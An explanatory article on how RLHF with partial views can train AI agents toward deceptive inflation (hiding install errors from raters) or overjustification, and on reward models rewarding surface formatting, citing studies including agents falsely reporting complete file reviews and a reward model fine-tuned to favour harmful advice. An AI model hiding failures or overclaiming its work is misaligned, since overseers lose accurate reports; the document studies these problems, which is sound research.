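A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a probability p that the agent hid a failure and 1 − p that it made no attempt. The rater's expected value for the log is therefore p × (−4) + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 5p.

A fairly trusting rater might have p = 0.1 and so value an empty log at 0.5, a little more than an error message. When comparing a hidden failure with a visible one, this rater chooses the hidden failure 62% of the time, but would choose it only about 2% of the time with the full record. The reward model learns to score the hidden failure higher, even if its own input includes the command that discarded the errors. The same problem may have affected the robot hand that only appeared to grasp objects.

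The policy chooses between three ways of behaving. At p = 0.1, they compare as follows.

| Policy | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 3 | 3 |
| Install and hide errors | 1 | 3.25 |
| Don't install | 1 | 0.5 |

Hiding errors looks worth 3.25 on average, because half the attempts succeed and look worth 6, while the other half leave an empty log that looks worth 0.5. Training therefore favors hiding errors, although showing them is worth three times as much. In general, hiding errors looks worth 3.5 − 2.5p, so training favors it whenever p is below 0.2. If the rater is suspicious enough that p is above 0.2, training favors showing errors, which is the right policy.

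More suspicion is not always enough, though. Suppose the install succeeds only one time in ten. The best policy is then to leave it alone, which is worth 1, compared with 0.6 for trying openly. But trying and hiding the errors looks best if p is below 0.2, and trying openly looks best if p is above that. Leaving the install alone never looks best, because it always produces an empty log, while a hidden attempt produces either the same log or a success message. Lang and colleagues prove the same result for their version of the example when the chance of success is below a third.

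### Two ways to go wrong

Lang and colleagues distinguish the two failures by how the rater's estimate differs from the truth. A trajectory's overestimation error is how much better it looks to the rater than it is, and its underestimation error is how much worse it looks. Each error is zero if the rater doesn't misjudge the trajectory in that direction. A policy's overestimation and underestimation errors are the averages of these over the trajectories it produces.

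A policy shows **deceptive inflation** relative to a reference policy, here the truly best one, if it has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the rater. In the install example at p = 0.1, each hidden failure looks 4.5 points better than it is. Failures happen half the time, so the policy that hides errors has an average overestimation error of 2.25, while the policy that shows them has none.

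This definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. The researchers base it on an account of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. A policy could meet the definition just because training reinforced discarding error messages, even if the model doesn't represent the rater.

A policy shows **overjustification** if its average underestimation error and its true value are both lower than the reference policy's. The researchers compare it to a PhD student who meets with an adviser for an hour a week. The student could describe the past week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan, but instead spends the whole hour on the past week, which leaves the adviser better informed but uses the time badly.

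The paper's second example is an installer that logs only errors, so a successful install leaves the log empty. Suppose this outcome is worth 4. The agent can also turn on a long, detailed log that proves the install worked, but the user dislikes the clutter, so that outcome is worth only 3. Not attempting the install is worth 0 and also leaves the log empty. For now, assume every attempt succeeds.

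A doubtful rater who sees an empty log might think there is a 50% chance that the install happened. The rater would then value the silent success at 2 and the detailed log at 3, so training favors the detailed log. This eliminates the rater's 2-point underestimation but lowers the true value from 4 to 3.

A more trusting rater doesn't solve this problem. If the rater thinks a silent success is more than 75% likely, an empty log looks better than a detailed one. But the agent can also produce an empty log by doing nothing, which then scores the same as a quiet install. If there is any chance that an install will fail and leave an error message, doing nothing scores higher, so the trusting rater encourages idleness. Neither this rater nor a doubtful one, who encourages needless proof, leads the agent to the quiet install that the user wants. The same is true in the paper's version.

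A policy can also learn to conceal things it didn't cause. In another of the paper's examples, an agent sometimes starts in a bad situation by chance. It passes up a reward along the way because collecting it would reveal where it started.

### Why at least one must occur

The central theorem states that a policy trained this way must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy. It has three conditions:

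- Each trajectory always produces the same view.
- The trained policy looks as good as any policy can, but is not truly best.
- The truly best policy does not look equally good to the rater.

The proof takes only a few steps. For any trajectory, the observation return minus the true value equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, since at least one of the two errors is always zero. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives:

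value to the rater − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

The trained policy looks better to raters than the best policy but is actually worse, so the gap between how good it looks and how good it is must be larger. That gap equals the raters' overestimation minus their underestimation, so the trained policy must produce more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation in a policy that looks better is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation in a policy that is worse is called overjustification.

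When p = 0.1, hiding errors raises the left side from 0 to 2.25, entirely by increasing overestimation. Turning on the detailed log raises it from −2 to 0, entirely by removing underestimation.

The third condition rules out ties. At exactly p = 0.2, hiding and showing errors both look worth 3, so training could lead to either. If it leads to hiding, the rater still overestimates the result, but hiding doesn't look better than showing, so this doesn't meet the definition of deceptive inflation.

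*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality. The evaluation error must shift in the trained policy's favor by at least as much as the policy loses in true value. Hiding errors at p = 0.1 loses 2 points of true value but shifts the evaluation error by 2.25 points in the policy's favor, so it looks 0.25 points better than showing errors.

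The theorem is nearly true by definition, and the same arithmetic works for any proxy score on the same scale as the true value. It doesn't show how often partial views mislead raters, how much value is lost or which failure to expect. Developers can use it to decide what to check for, since a developer who looks only for hidden failures will miss a model that wastes the user's time on reassuring evidence.

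A policy that raters misjudge can still be a good one. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which raters overestimate the trained policy, but it is still the best available. In another case, raters underestimate the trained policy, but a better one is available.

### What the labels leave open

These failures arise partly because standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything. If the developer knew exactly what raters see and what they believe about the rest, they could fit the reward model to values that explain the labels given those beliefs. But Lang and colleagues show that even with this knowledge and unlimited labels, several sets of values may fit every label equally well.

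In the install example at p = 0.1, the labels reveal that an empty log looks worth 0.5 points more than an error message. If an error message is worth 0, a developer who knows p can write:

0.1 × (value of a hidden failure) + 0.9 × (value of no attempt) = 0.5

This is one equation with two unknowns. The table shows three solutions, all of which predict the same labels.

| | True values | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
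|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden failure | −4 | 5 | −13 |
| No attempt | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Empty log, to the rater | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Policy of hiding errors | 1 | 5.5 | −3.5 |
| Policy of showing errors | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Best policy | Show errors | Hide errors | Show errors |

A reward model that learned the first alternative would train the policy to hide errors, and more comparisons of these logs could not correct it. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls this partial identifiability, meaning that several reward functions are equally plausible given the feedback.

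The ambiguity theorem describes exactly which alternatives remain. In the model, a trajectory's value is the sum of the rewards for the states it passes through. An alternative fits all the labels if its difference from the true values, apart from a constant, averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every view and can be built from rewards for individual states. The set of such differences is ker B ∩ im Γ, where B is the table of the rater's beliefs and Γ adds up the rewards. The first alternative in the table raises the value of the hidden failure by 9 and lowers the value of making no attempt by 1. Weighted by the rater's beliefs, these changes cancel (0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0), so the rater's choices don't change.

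Correcting for the rater's beliefs can even produce a worse policy. At p = 0.3, standard RLHF correctly leads the policy to show errors. But the labels would also fit a value of 3 for a hidden failure and −2 for no attempt, and under those values the best policy is to hide errors. The paper has a similar example in which some of the values that fit the labels lead to a worse policy than standard RLHF does.

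Sometimes the ambiguity disappears because the same states also occur in trajectories that the rater can identify. In the logging example, suppose other logs show that doing nothing is worth 0. If a rater who thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean silent success or doing nothing values it at 2, the silent success must be worth 4, which is correct. The paper's own logging example has no ambiguity for a similar reason. In another case, two hidden states look identical but tend to last for different lengths of time, and that difference is enough to work out their separate values.

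Random noise is also less harmful than a view that merges different outcomes. Suppose two equally likely outcomes are worth −1 and 2, and the view shows the wrong one a third of the time. A rater who knows this will assign a value of 0 when the view shows the first outcome and 1 when it shows the second. The difference shrinks from 3 to 1, but a developer who knows the error rate can recover the original values.

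In practice, developers would know the rater's beliefs only roughly. If there is no ambiguity, the researchers prove that small enough errors in the assumed beliefs lead to small errors in the inferred values. How small they must be depends on the case. In the logging example, a developer who assumes a belief of 55% when it is really 50% will value the silent success at 3.6 instead of 4. If the developer assumes 10% when the belief is 5%, the inferred value is 2, half the true value.

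### Tests with a simulated rater

Lang and colleagues tested both examples in small simulations, comparing standard RLHF with a version given the rater's beliefs. A formula replaced the rater, and the reward learner received the exact choice probabilities for 28 pairs of trajectories. A standard algorithm then computed the best policy for the learned rewards. The success probabilities and beliefs in this table come from the paper.

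| Example, chance of success | Rater's belief when the log is silent | Standard RLHF | RLHF with known beliefs | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Show errors |
| Install, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Install, show errors | Don't install | Don't install |
| Logging, 50% | 90% silent success | Don't install | Install quietly | Install quietly |
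| Logging, 50% | 10% silent success | Install with detailed log | Install quietly | Install quietly |

Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of the four cases, while the version that knew the rater's beliefs found it in three. The researchers attribute that version's one failure to ambiguity. The second case was also ambiguous, and they consider the version's success there luck. Only the two logging results therefore show what the method can reliably do.

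They also varied the rater's beliefs and the penalty for hiding errors or producing clutter. In the install example, standard RLHF switched from one policy to the other exactly where the theory predicted. In the logging example, the results matched the predictions in all but four settings. These exceptions may have occurred because the learner had to build each trajectory's score from rewards for individual states, and the observation return can't always be built that way.

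These simulations confirm the mathematics in cases small enough to solve by hand. They don't measure what real raters believe about an empty log. The positivity bias that Siro and colleagues found is a hint, since we would expect it if people tend to give hidden material the benefit of the doubt. In separate experiments, researchers trained language models on feedback from people who had little time to check the answers.

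### How well do the assumptions hold?

The model assumes that raters choose rationally, by working out an average value over everything that might have happened. Lang and colleagues accept that people don't do this. They call the assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. But the problems could be milder. In the install example, a rater who refused to prefer an empty log to an error message would remove the reward for hiding errors. Christiano and colleagues gave raters a similar rule, telling them to prefer a visibly upright pendulum to one that had left the screen.

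But no rule for comparing views works in every case, as another of the paper's examples shows. In the photo task, suppose a careful clean-up occasionally crashes with a visible error, a careless one never does, and the two produce identical reports when they don't crash. If raters prefer the report to the crash message, the careless clean-up scores higher. If they prefer the crash message, a policy that always crashes scores highest, so the careful clean-up can't score highest whichever they prefer.

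**Fixed beliefs.** In the model, the rater's beliefs don't depend on how the policy behaves. The researchers show that if a rater knew exactly what the policy does and reasoned perfectly, the policy's average observation return would equal its true value. For example, a rater who knows that the agent always attempts the install and hides errors would recognise every empty log as a failure, and would correctly value the policy at 1.

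Real raters are somewhere in between. They may grow suspicious if someone tells them about earlier hidden failures, but the rating tool won't reveal those failures. If developers collect new labels during training, the policy could switch from hiding errors to showing them, since a rise in p from 0.1 to 0.3 is enough to make showing errors look best. It could return to hiding them once the raters relax. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes the broader hypothesis that a rater's state shifts over time, whereas standard RLHF treats disagreement as noise around a fixed preference. It also describes patterns in the data that would support or weaken this hypothesis.

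The theorem assumes that observations are deterministic, meaning that a given trajectory always produces the same view. This fails if a page renders differently on different screens, or if some raters skip the end of an answer. Suppose an error near the end makes answer B worth 4 points less than answer A, but only half the raters read that far. Those who do will choose A 98% of the time, and the rest will choose A 50% of the time, for an overall rate of 74%. The formula turns 74% into a gap of about 1 point, although the raters' estimates of the two answers differ by 2 points on average. The learned score therefore isn't the average observation return, so the theorem doesn't apply as stated. The reward model still understates the error, in this case by more than the theory suggests. The ambiguity theorem doesn't require deterministic observations.

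**Unlimited data.** With few labels, a reward model also makes ordinary sampling errors. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, derive a limit on the error of a reward model trained on a finite number of comparisons. One part of the limit shrinks to zero as comparisons accumulate. Another part comes from the learning system's mistaken beliefs about the hidden state and does not shrink. Since these are not the rater's beliefs, the result doesn't directly test the model of Lang and colleagues. But a bias shared by all raters is similar in that more labels can't remove it either.

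The theorem also concerns policies that fully maximize the score, while real training usually limits how far the policy can move from its starting point. This limit may not give much protection. In the install example at p = 0.1, hiding errors scores only 0.25 higher than showing them. Suppose the starting model hides errors 1% of the time and otherwise shows them. With the penalty weight of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, the policy with the highest penalized score would hide errors about 60% of the time. The scale of these scores is invented, so the 60% figure only illustrates how a small advantage can have a large effect.

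### Where the model fits poorly

The model fits best when a tool produces the rater's view automatically, as with a log of commands, and less well when the agent writes the report itself. Lang and colleagues deliberately exclude that second case by assuming that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the environment. In the install example, the agent can delete an error message, but it can't write "installed successfully" after a failure. A trusting rater would value that false message at 6 and an empty log at 0.5.

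False reports of this kind are common. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 AI models, working as agents, to review collections of files and then compared their final reports with the record of what they had opened. The agents failed to open every file in 68% of runs, even though reading a single line counted as opening a file. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. The study tested finished models, so it can't show whether training on human preferences caused the false reports. But a rater who reads only the closing message may be relying on an inaccurate account of the work.

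A rater who sees a model's whole trajectory may still be unable to judge it. For example, a rater without the right training can't tell whether a long mathematical proof is correct. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) treat this problem as separate from missing information. They also think it is unrealistic to assume that people assign probabilities to entire trajectories, and they propose a model in which raters hold beliefs about broader features, such as whether a proof is correct.

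In open-ended work, nobody can list all the possible trajectories. The install example has only a few, so a developer could write down a belief for each one. An agent that spends hours editing a company's code could have done almost anything, and Li and colleagues argue that beliefs specified by hand don't carry over to such tasks. Two very different pieces of work can still produce the same report, but a developer can no longer calculate the level of suspicion at which hiding a failure stops benefiting the agent.

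The model also assumes that raters think about what they can't see. Someone comparing two closing messages may prefer the clearer one and never wonder which commands the agent ran. Their choices would still train the policy to improve its reports, but a method that corrects for raters' beliefs about the hidden work wouldn't help, because the choices didn't depend on such beliefs.

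## Do reward models learn the surface features that raters see?

Lang and colleagues assumed a reward model that reproduces raters' choices exactly. A real reward model learns from a limited number of labels, and many scoring rules can fit them. Some of those rules rely on surface features, such as length, bold text or lists, which are visible without checking the content. A reward model that learns such a rule can score an answer highly for its formatting even when the raters would have rejected it.

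### Where a preference for bold text could come from

If a reward model gives higher scores to answers with bold text, it may have learned this from raters who prefer bold text. An experimenter can check by showing raters the same answer with and without bold, in random order. If they choose the bold version more than half the time, their preference is at least part of the explanation.

Raters who don't care about bold text may still choose answers that contain it more often, because the models that write better answers also use more of it. Bold text then predicts which answer wins, so a reward model can fit the labels better by rewarding it. An experimenter could test for this by adding or removing bold text at random before the raters judge, so that it no longer goes with better content, and training a new reward model on the new labels. The new model should prefer bold text only if the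 raters do.

A reward model also usually starts as a language model already trained on a huge amount of text, often with chat training as well, so it may link bold text with good writing before it receives any preference labels. Researchers can test this by training reward models from several starting models on labels that carry no information about bold text. If the preference for bold text remains and differs between starting models, it probably came from the earlier training.

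All of these explanations can be true at once. Published studies have run parts of the tests but not the full set.

### Small differences in the labels, large ones in the scores

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often reward models and AI judges preferred an answer with a particular format to the same answer without it. The formats were bold text, lists, emoji, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative opening such as "Sure". For each one, the researchers made 200 pairs by removing the format from answers that contained it.

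Zhang and colleagues did not show these pairs to people. To assess human preferences, the final version of their paper, published in 2025, compares how often each format appears in winning and losing answers from about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena. It does the same for the 700,000 comparisons used to train FsfairX, an open reward model. The first two columns below show the share of answers with each format that won, calculated from their figures. These shares include pairs in which both answers had the format, which pulls them toward 50%.

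| Format | Won in Arena votes | Won in FsfairX's training data | FsfairX, same text with and without | GPT-4 Turbo, same text with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 63% | 58% | 95.5% | 89.5% |
| List | 55% | 58% | 68.5% | 75.8% |
| Link | 53% | 53% | 64.5% | 87.3% |
| Affirmative opening | 53% | 52% | 59.5% | 88.8% |
| Exclamation mark | 54% | 49% | 28.5% | 80.5% |
| Emoji | 54% | 45% | 15% | 86.8% |

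FsfairX's preference matches the direction of its training data on all six formats, including the two that lost slightly more often than they won. This suggests that much of its preference came from the data. The match doesn't show whether raters liked bold text itself or whether the answers with bold text were better, because the answers in the training data also differed in content.

The 58% and 95.5% figures measure different things, so the jump between them need not mean that the reward model grossly exaggerates the preference. A win rate counts how often one score is higher than another and ignores the size of the gap. Suppose people shown identical text choose the bold version 55% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a score difference of 0.2. A reward model that learned this perfectly would add 0.2 for bold every time and so favor bold in 100% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues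 treat 50% as unbiased for a reward model, which is right only if people are indifferent to the format.

The win rates are better evidence about attempts to fix reward models. Another team had fine-tuned FsfairX on data meant to remove several known biases, but not formatting bias. After that, the model's win rate for bold text fell to 77.5%, but its win rate for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

### Asking people about the same pairs

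*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) showed people matched pairs of answers that differed in length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to increase one of these features, then rewrote the result to reduce it again, so that both versions in a pair were the model's rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The researchers compared the majority choice with the scores of four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a widely used open collection of preference data.

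For list structure, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in only about 15% of pairs. The models scored the list higher in most pairs, so people must have usually preferred it too. For jargon and vagueness, the choices differed in more than 50% of pairs. Answers with jargon won 54.4% of the time against answers without it in the training data, but when jargon was nearly the only difference, people favored it much less than the reward models did. The raters' taste therefore explains the models' preference for lists fairly well but explains their preference for jargon poorly. Jargon probably accompanied something else that the labels favored, or the pretrained models already favored it.

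Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with people 39% of the time. Some of that disagreement is noise. If each person picks the longer answer with a probability of 55%, a majority of three will pick the shorter one in about 43% of pairs, and even a perfect reward model would disagree with those majorities. Noise is a less plausible explanation for the correlations. On average, having more of a feature correlated weakly with fewer human votes (−0.12) but with higher reward-model scores (+0.36).

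### Planting a bias with a few hundred pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested how easily labels can create a preference for a format. They removed every pair containing bold text or lists from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4. They then added a few pairs that differed only in format, with the formatted version labelled as better. The table shows how often the resulting reward models favored each format.

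| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold | List |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The unfiltered dataset had about 72,000 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500. The experiment provides the clearest causal evidence that labels can teach a reward model to favor formatting, because the researchers controlled what they added. But this may be harder in practice, because after the filtering, the added pairs were the only evidence about bold text in the dataset. In a dataset with thousands of bold answers that lost, 500 such pairs would probably have less effect.

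In the first row, the reward model favored bold text in 57.5% of pairs, although its preference data contained none. With 200 test pairs, the 95% interval is about 51% to 64%, so this is weak evidence of a bias toward bold text from pretraining. There is no sign of a similar bias toward lists.

A small dataset can also change a reward model already trained on an enormous one. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) took two reward models trained on 26 million pairs and fine-tuned them on 1,000 more. Their main experiment trained the models to favor harmful advice, but the control is more relevant here. Both answers in each control pair gave sound medical advice, and the politer one was labeled as better. Before this training, one of the models never scored harmful advice above sound advice in 799 test pairs. Afterwards it did so in 9.5% of them, and in 22% of the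 medical ones. The average gap between the scores of sound and harmful answers shrank from 37 points to 3, partly because all the scores moved closer together. Although no label favored harmful advice, training hard on a surface feature seems to have made the model less able to score answers by their content.

### Selecting the best of several answers

A reward model's slight preference matters more once its scores are used for selection. The simplest case is best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score.

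Suppose a policy writes four answers about how to descale a kettle, and their content merits scores of 2.0, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.1. Only the 1.8 answer uses bold text. The reward model adds 0.3 for that, which gives it the highest total, 2.1, so it is chosen. If the policy had written only one answer, the bonus would not have affected the choice. With more answers, a formatted one is more likely to be close enough to the best to overtake it. In the extreme case where all the answers are equally good and 40% use bold text, the chosen answer is bold 40% of the time with one candidate, 87% with four, and almost always with 16.

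The measured growth was much smaller. Zhang and colleagues generated the candidates with the chat model Llama-3-8B and scored them with a reward model they had trained to have both biases. As n grew, the share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. The planted bonus was therefore consistent but modest, and other differences between the answers usually determined which one was chosen.

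Training can go further because it changes what the policy writes. In another experiment, the researchers began with a version of Llama that rarely used bold text. For each prompt, it wrote several answers, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and direct preference optimization trained the policy to favor the best. The researchers trained one policy on all of the roughly 60,000 prompts in a single round. They trained another in three rounds, with each later round using answers from the policy updated in the previous round. They trained a third with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

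| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27% |
| One round | 4.2% | 45% |
| Three rounds | 26.9% | 56% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 47% |
| An earlier project's policy, no planted bias | 41.5% | 49% |

With the same number of prompts, repeated rounds had a much larger effect than a single round. After the first round, the policy produced a few more bold answers, so the reward model had more of them to select from in the next. The last row may be the most important, because bold text grew a hundredfold from the same starting policy even though the reward model was trained on a larger, ordinary collection of preference data.

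Some of this growth may be harmless or even useful. If better answers tend to contain more bold text, a reward model that selects for quality will also increase the amount of bold. The three-round policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, rose from 10% to 33%, but the judge is GPT-4, which also favors answers with bold text. On a test of school mathematics, where formatting can't help, accuracy rose only from 76.9% to 80.5%.

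### When the better-looking answer is wrong

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether style sways reward models' judgments of correctness. It has 1,327 prompts on general knowledge, code, mathematics and safety, each with a right and a wrong answer. Each answer is written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the "Easy" comparisons, the right answer has the more elaborate style. In the "Normal" ones the styles match, and in the "Hard" ones the wrong answer is more elaborate.

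For a prompt about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a sentence correctly saying that the cat illustrates superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" replaced by "entanglement". Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the incorrect sentence raised its score to 4.66.

In 2024, the leading reward models scored about 70% overall but only 46.6% on the Hard comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) trained standard reward models on the Skywork data, one built on Google's Gemma 2 and one on Meta's Llama 3.1. The Gemma model got 87.6% of Easy, 70.6% of Normal and 42.4% of Hard comparisons right. The gap between Easy and Hard was 45 points for Gemma and 40 for Llama. These similar gaps suggest that the shared data is the main source of the problem, although both starting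 models could have had the same bias before this training.

Better data seems to help. According to Wang and colleagues, the most robust published results on this benchmark come from reward models trained on 26 million pairs, selected from a pool of 40 million. Puri and Prakash altered these same models with 1,000 pairs.

### General rules and memorized exceptions

A reward model can get its training pairs right by learning a general rule and memorizing the cases that break it. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated the two by training the same small reward model on 25 subsets of a dataset. Each pair was in 20 subsets and missing from five. For example, if the reward model gives the response the human chose a probability of 0.9 when it has trained on the pair and 0.3 when it hasn't, the difference of 0.6 measures how much it memorized that pair.

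The researchers did this for two human-labelled datasets: PRISM, which also supplied the answers for the text and speech experiment, and a larger one called Community. They described each answer with 84 features and fitted a model to see which features were associated with memorization.

Favoring longer or more complex answers behaved like a general rule in the reward model. It tended to predict the human choice correctly without having seen the pair when that choice was the longer or more complex answer, but it had to memorize pairs in which people chose the simpler one. In PRISM, the most heavily memorized pairs often had a very short preferred answer, sometimes a single word. Favoring answers that complied with the request was another general rule, and refusals that people preferred were exceptions to it.

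In PRISM, where the answers came from 21 language models, the strongest predictor was which model had written each answer. The reward model apparently learned to give higher scores to answers in the style of models that people usually liked. This is hard to correct by adjusting for length or bold text, because a model's style includes many small features that nobody has listed.

High accuracy on the training labels should therefore give a developer little reassurance, because the reward model may correctly score every brief, correct answer in the training set and still rely on length for a new prompt. The results are associations, and each pair was held out only five times, so the estimates for individual pairs are noisy. A smaller run with a larger reward model led to the same conclusions.

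### Reweighting 74,508 pairs

If the bias comes from the data, a developer can try to correct the data without collecting new labels. Wang and colleagues estimated how each of 74,508 Skywork pairs affects a reward model's results on *RM-Bench*, then retrained with more weight on the pairs that help on Hard comparisons.

To estimate the effect of a pair, they made many slightly altered copies of the trained reward model and looked at which errors rose and fell together:

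effect of pair z = −Cov(φ, ℓ_z − L)

Here φ is the penalty on one group of test comparisons, such as Hard, ℓ_z is the penalty on pair z, and L is the average training penalty. If the copies that fit pair z unusually well also do well on Hard comparisons, the effect is negative, so more weight on z should reduce the Hard penalty. The researchers then solved for the smallest set of weight changes predicted to lower the Hard penalty and raise the Easy penalty. About 5% of the pairs ended up with a negative weight, and the researchers swapped the winner and the loser in those pairs.

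The table shows accuracy before and after, averaged over five training runs.

| Type of prompt | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Harmful requests | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |
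| Overall | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |

Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard comparisons and fell by 14.0 on Easy ones. A loss on Easy comparisons is expected, since the old reward model got some of them right only because of their style. If style had no influence, accuracy would be about equal on Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. For general knowledge, accuracy on Easy and Hard comparisons did become equal. For code, accuracy did not change, and the 52% on Normal comparisons suggests that this reward model can hardly distinguish working code from broken code.

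The weights can also be used to audit the data. Pairs in which the winner was much longer tended to lose weight (a correlation of −0.23). Pairs in which the winner had more bullet points, numbered lists or headings also lost a little weight, but those correlations almost vanished among the 17,029 pairs with answers of nearly equal length. Most of the apparent effect of formatting in this dataset was therefore an effect of length. But length was not the only thing that mattered. When the researchers set the weights by length alone, they overcorrected, so that Hard accuracy ended up above Easy, and accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell far more.

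The reweighting's worst side effect was on harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The right response to these is a full answer, which is naturally longer than a refusal. The researchers traced the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal had lost to an answer at least twice as long. The reweighting had cut these pairs' average weight to 0.27 and reversed more than a quarter of them. Restoring them to full weight reduced the loss on Easy comparisons from 44 points to 13 and kept the overall gain on Hard ones.

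A more detailed version, which set a separate target for each type of prompt, avoided most of this damage and raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points. However, it gained only 10.2 points on Hard comparisons and lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2, where the simpler version lost 1.4. The weights also worked on smaller and larger Gemma models but added only 2.8 points on Llama.

All these gains are on the benchmark that defined the target, and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test. The method also takes a lot of computation, about 2,000 hours on high-end processors. SteerRM, a 2026 method that suppresses formatting-related features inside a reward model while the model runs, needs no retraining. Wang and colleagues report that its largest gain on Hard comparisons is 13.2 points, on a different reward model.

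### Teaching with constructed pairs

Other methods add training pairs to teach the reward model which features should and shouldn't matter. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the answer with more jargon or padding loses. After further training on these, their reward models disagreed with people in 32.5% of matched pairs, down from 39.4%. But the developer has to know in advance which features to penalize.

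*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method meant to avoid that requirement. A language model first lists the qualities that a good answer to the question needs, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an existing answer to make it better or worse on one of them, changing as little else as possible. For the kettle question, it might put the wrong ratio of vinegar to water into a correct answer. The pair goes into the training data with the better version marked as the winner. Because the two versions are so similar, the reward model has to detect the error to get the label right.

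Crome also takes two existing answers, attaches an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie. If the question is who painted *Guernica*, two answers about kettles are equally useless, however long or well formatted one of them is. For these pairs, the training penalty depends on Δ, the difference between the two scores:

penalty = −½ × [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. It rises to 0.81 if the reward model gives the longer answer one extra point, and to 1.13 if it gives two.

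This could fail if a reward model learned to give all irrelevant answers the same score but still rewarded length among relevant ones. The results suggest that what reward models learn from tied pairs carries over at least partly to relevant answers, since models trained with these pairs were more robust than those trained only on the improved and worsened answers.

Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench, an older general benchmark, from 81.2% to 87.8% when the reward model was built on Gemma 2 9B and compared both answers directly. Most of the gain came from safety and reasoning, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly, from 97.9% to 97.5%. When the reward model scored each answer separately, Crome was less accurate on difficult chat comparisons than RRM, a rival method (65.8% against 69.2%). A more direct test of surface features applies 23 kinds of change that should not affect the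 ranking, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Crome was more accurate than its rivals on 21 of them.

Crome also did better in best-of-n selection. With 32 candidates, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's choice in 45% of cases and the standard reward model's in 22%, with ties in the rest. GPT-4 is itself biased toward formatted answers, so its judgments are imperfect evidence on this question. However, Crome also did better on math problems, where answers can be checked.

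### Asterisks and bold type

A reward model's input includes the asterisks around a bold phrase, while the rater may see only bold type. This causes a training problem when raters see the same characters displayed in different ways. Suppose half of the labels come from a tool that renders Markdown, where the bold version of an answer wins 60% of the time. The other half come from a tool that shows raw text, where the asterisks irritate raters and the same version wins 40% of the time. The reward model receives identical inputs with an overall win rate of 50%, so it learns that bold text makes no difference, which is wrong for both displays. Including the display type in the reward model's input would resolve the conflict, but only if the pipeline recorded it with each label.

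Raters will probably reject an answer if an unclosed code block garbles the page, but the reward model has to learn that a few missing characters, in an answer of thousands, caused the rejection. It might instead learn to penalize the topic, or code blocks in general.

Matched pairs of formatted and unformatted text can't isolate the effect of the display, because they change both the characters and the appearance. A direct test would train one reward model on labels from raters who see rendered pages, and another on labels for the same answers from raters who see raw text. If the two models scored formatting differently, the display would be the cause. None of the studies described above ran this test.

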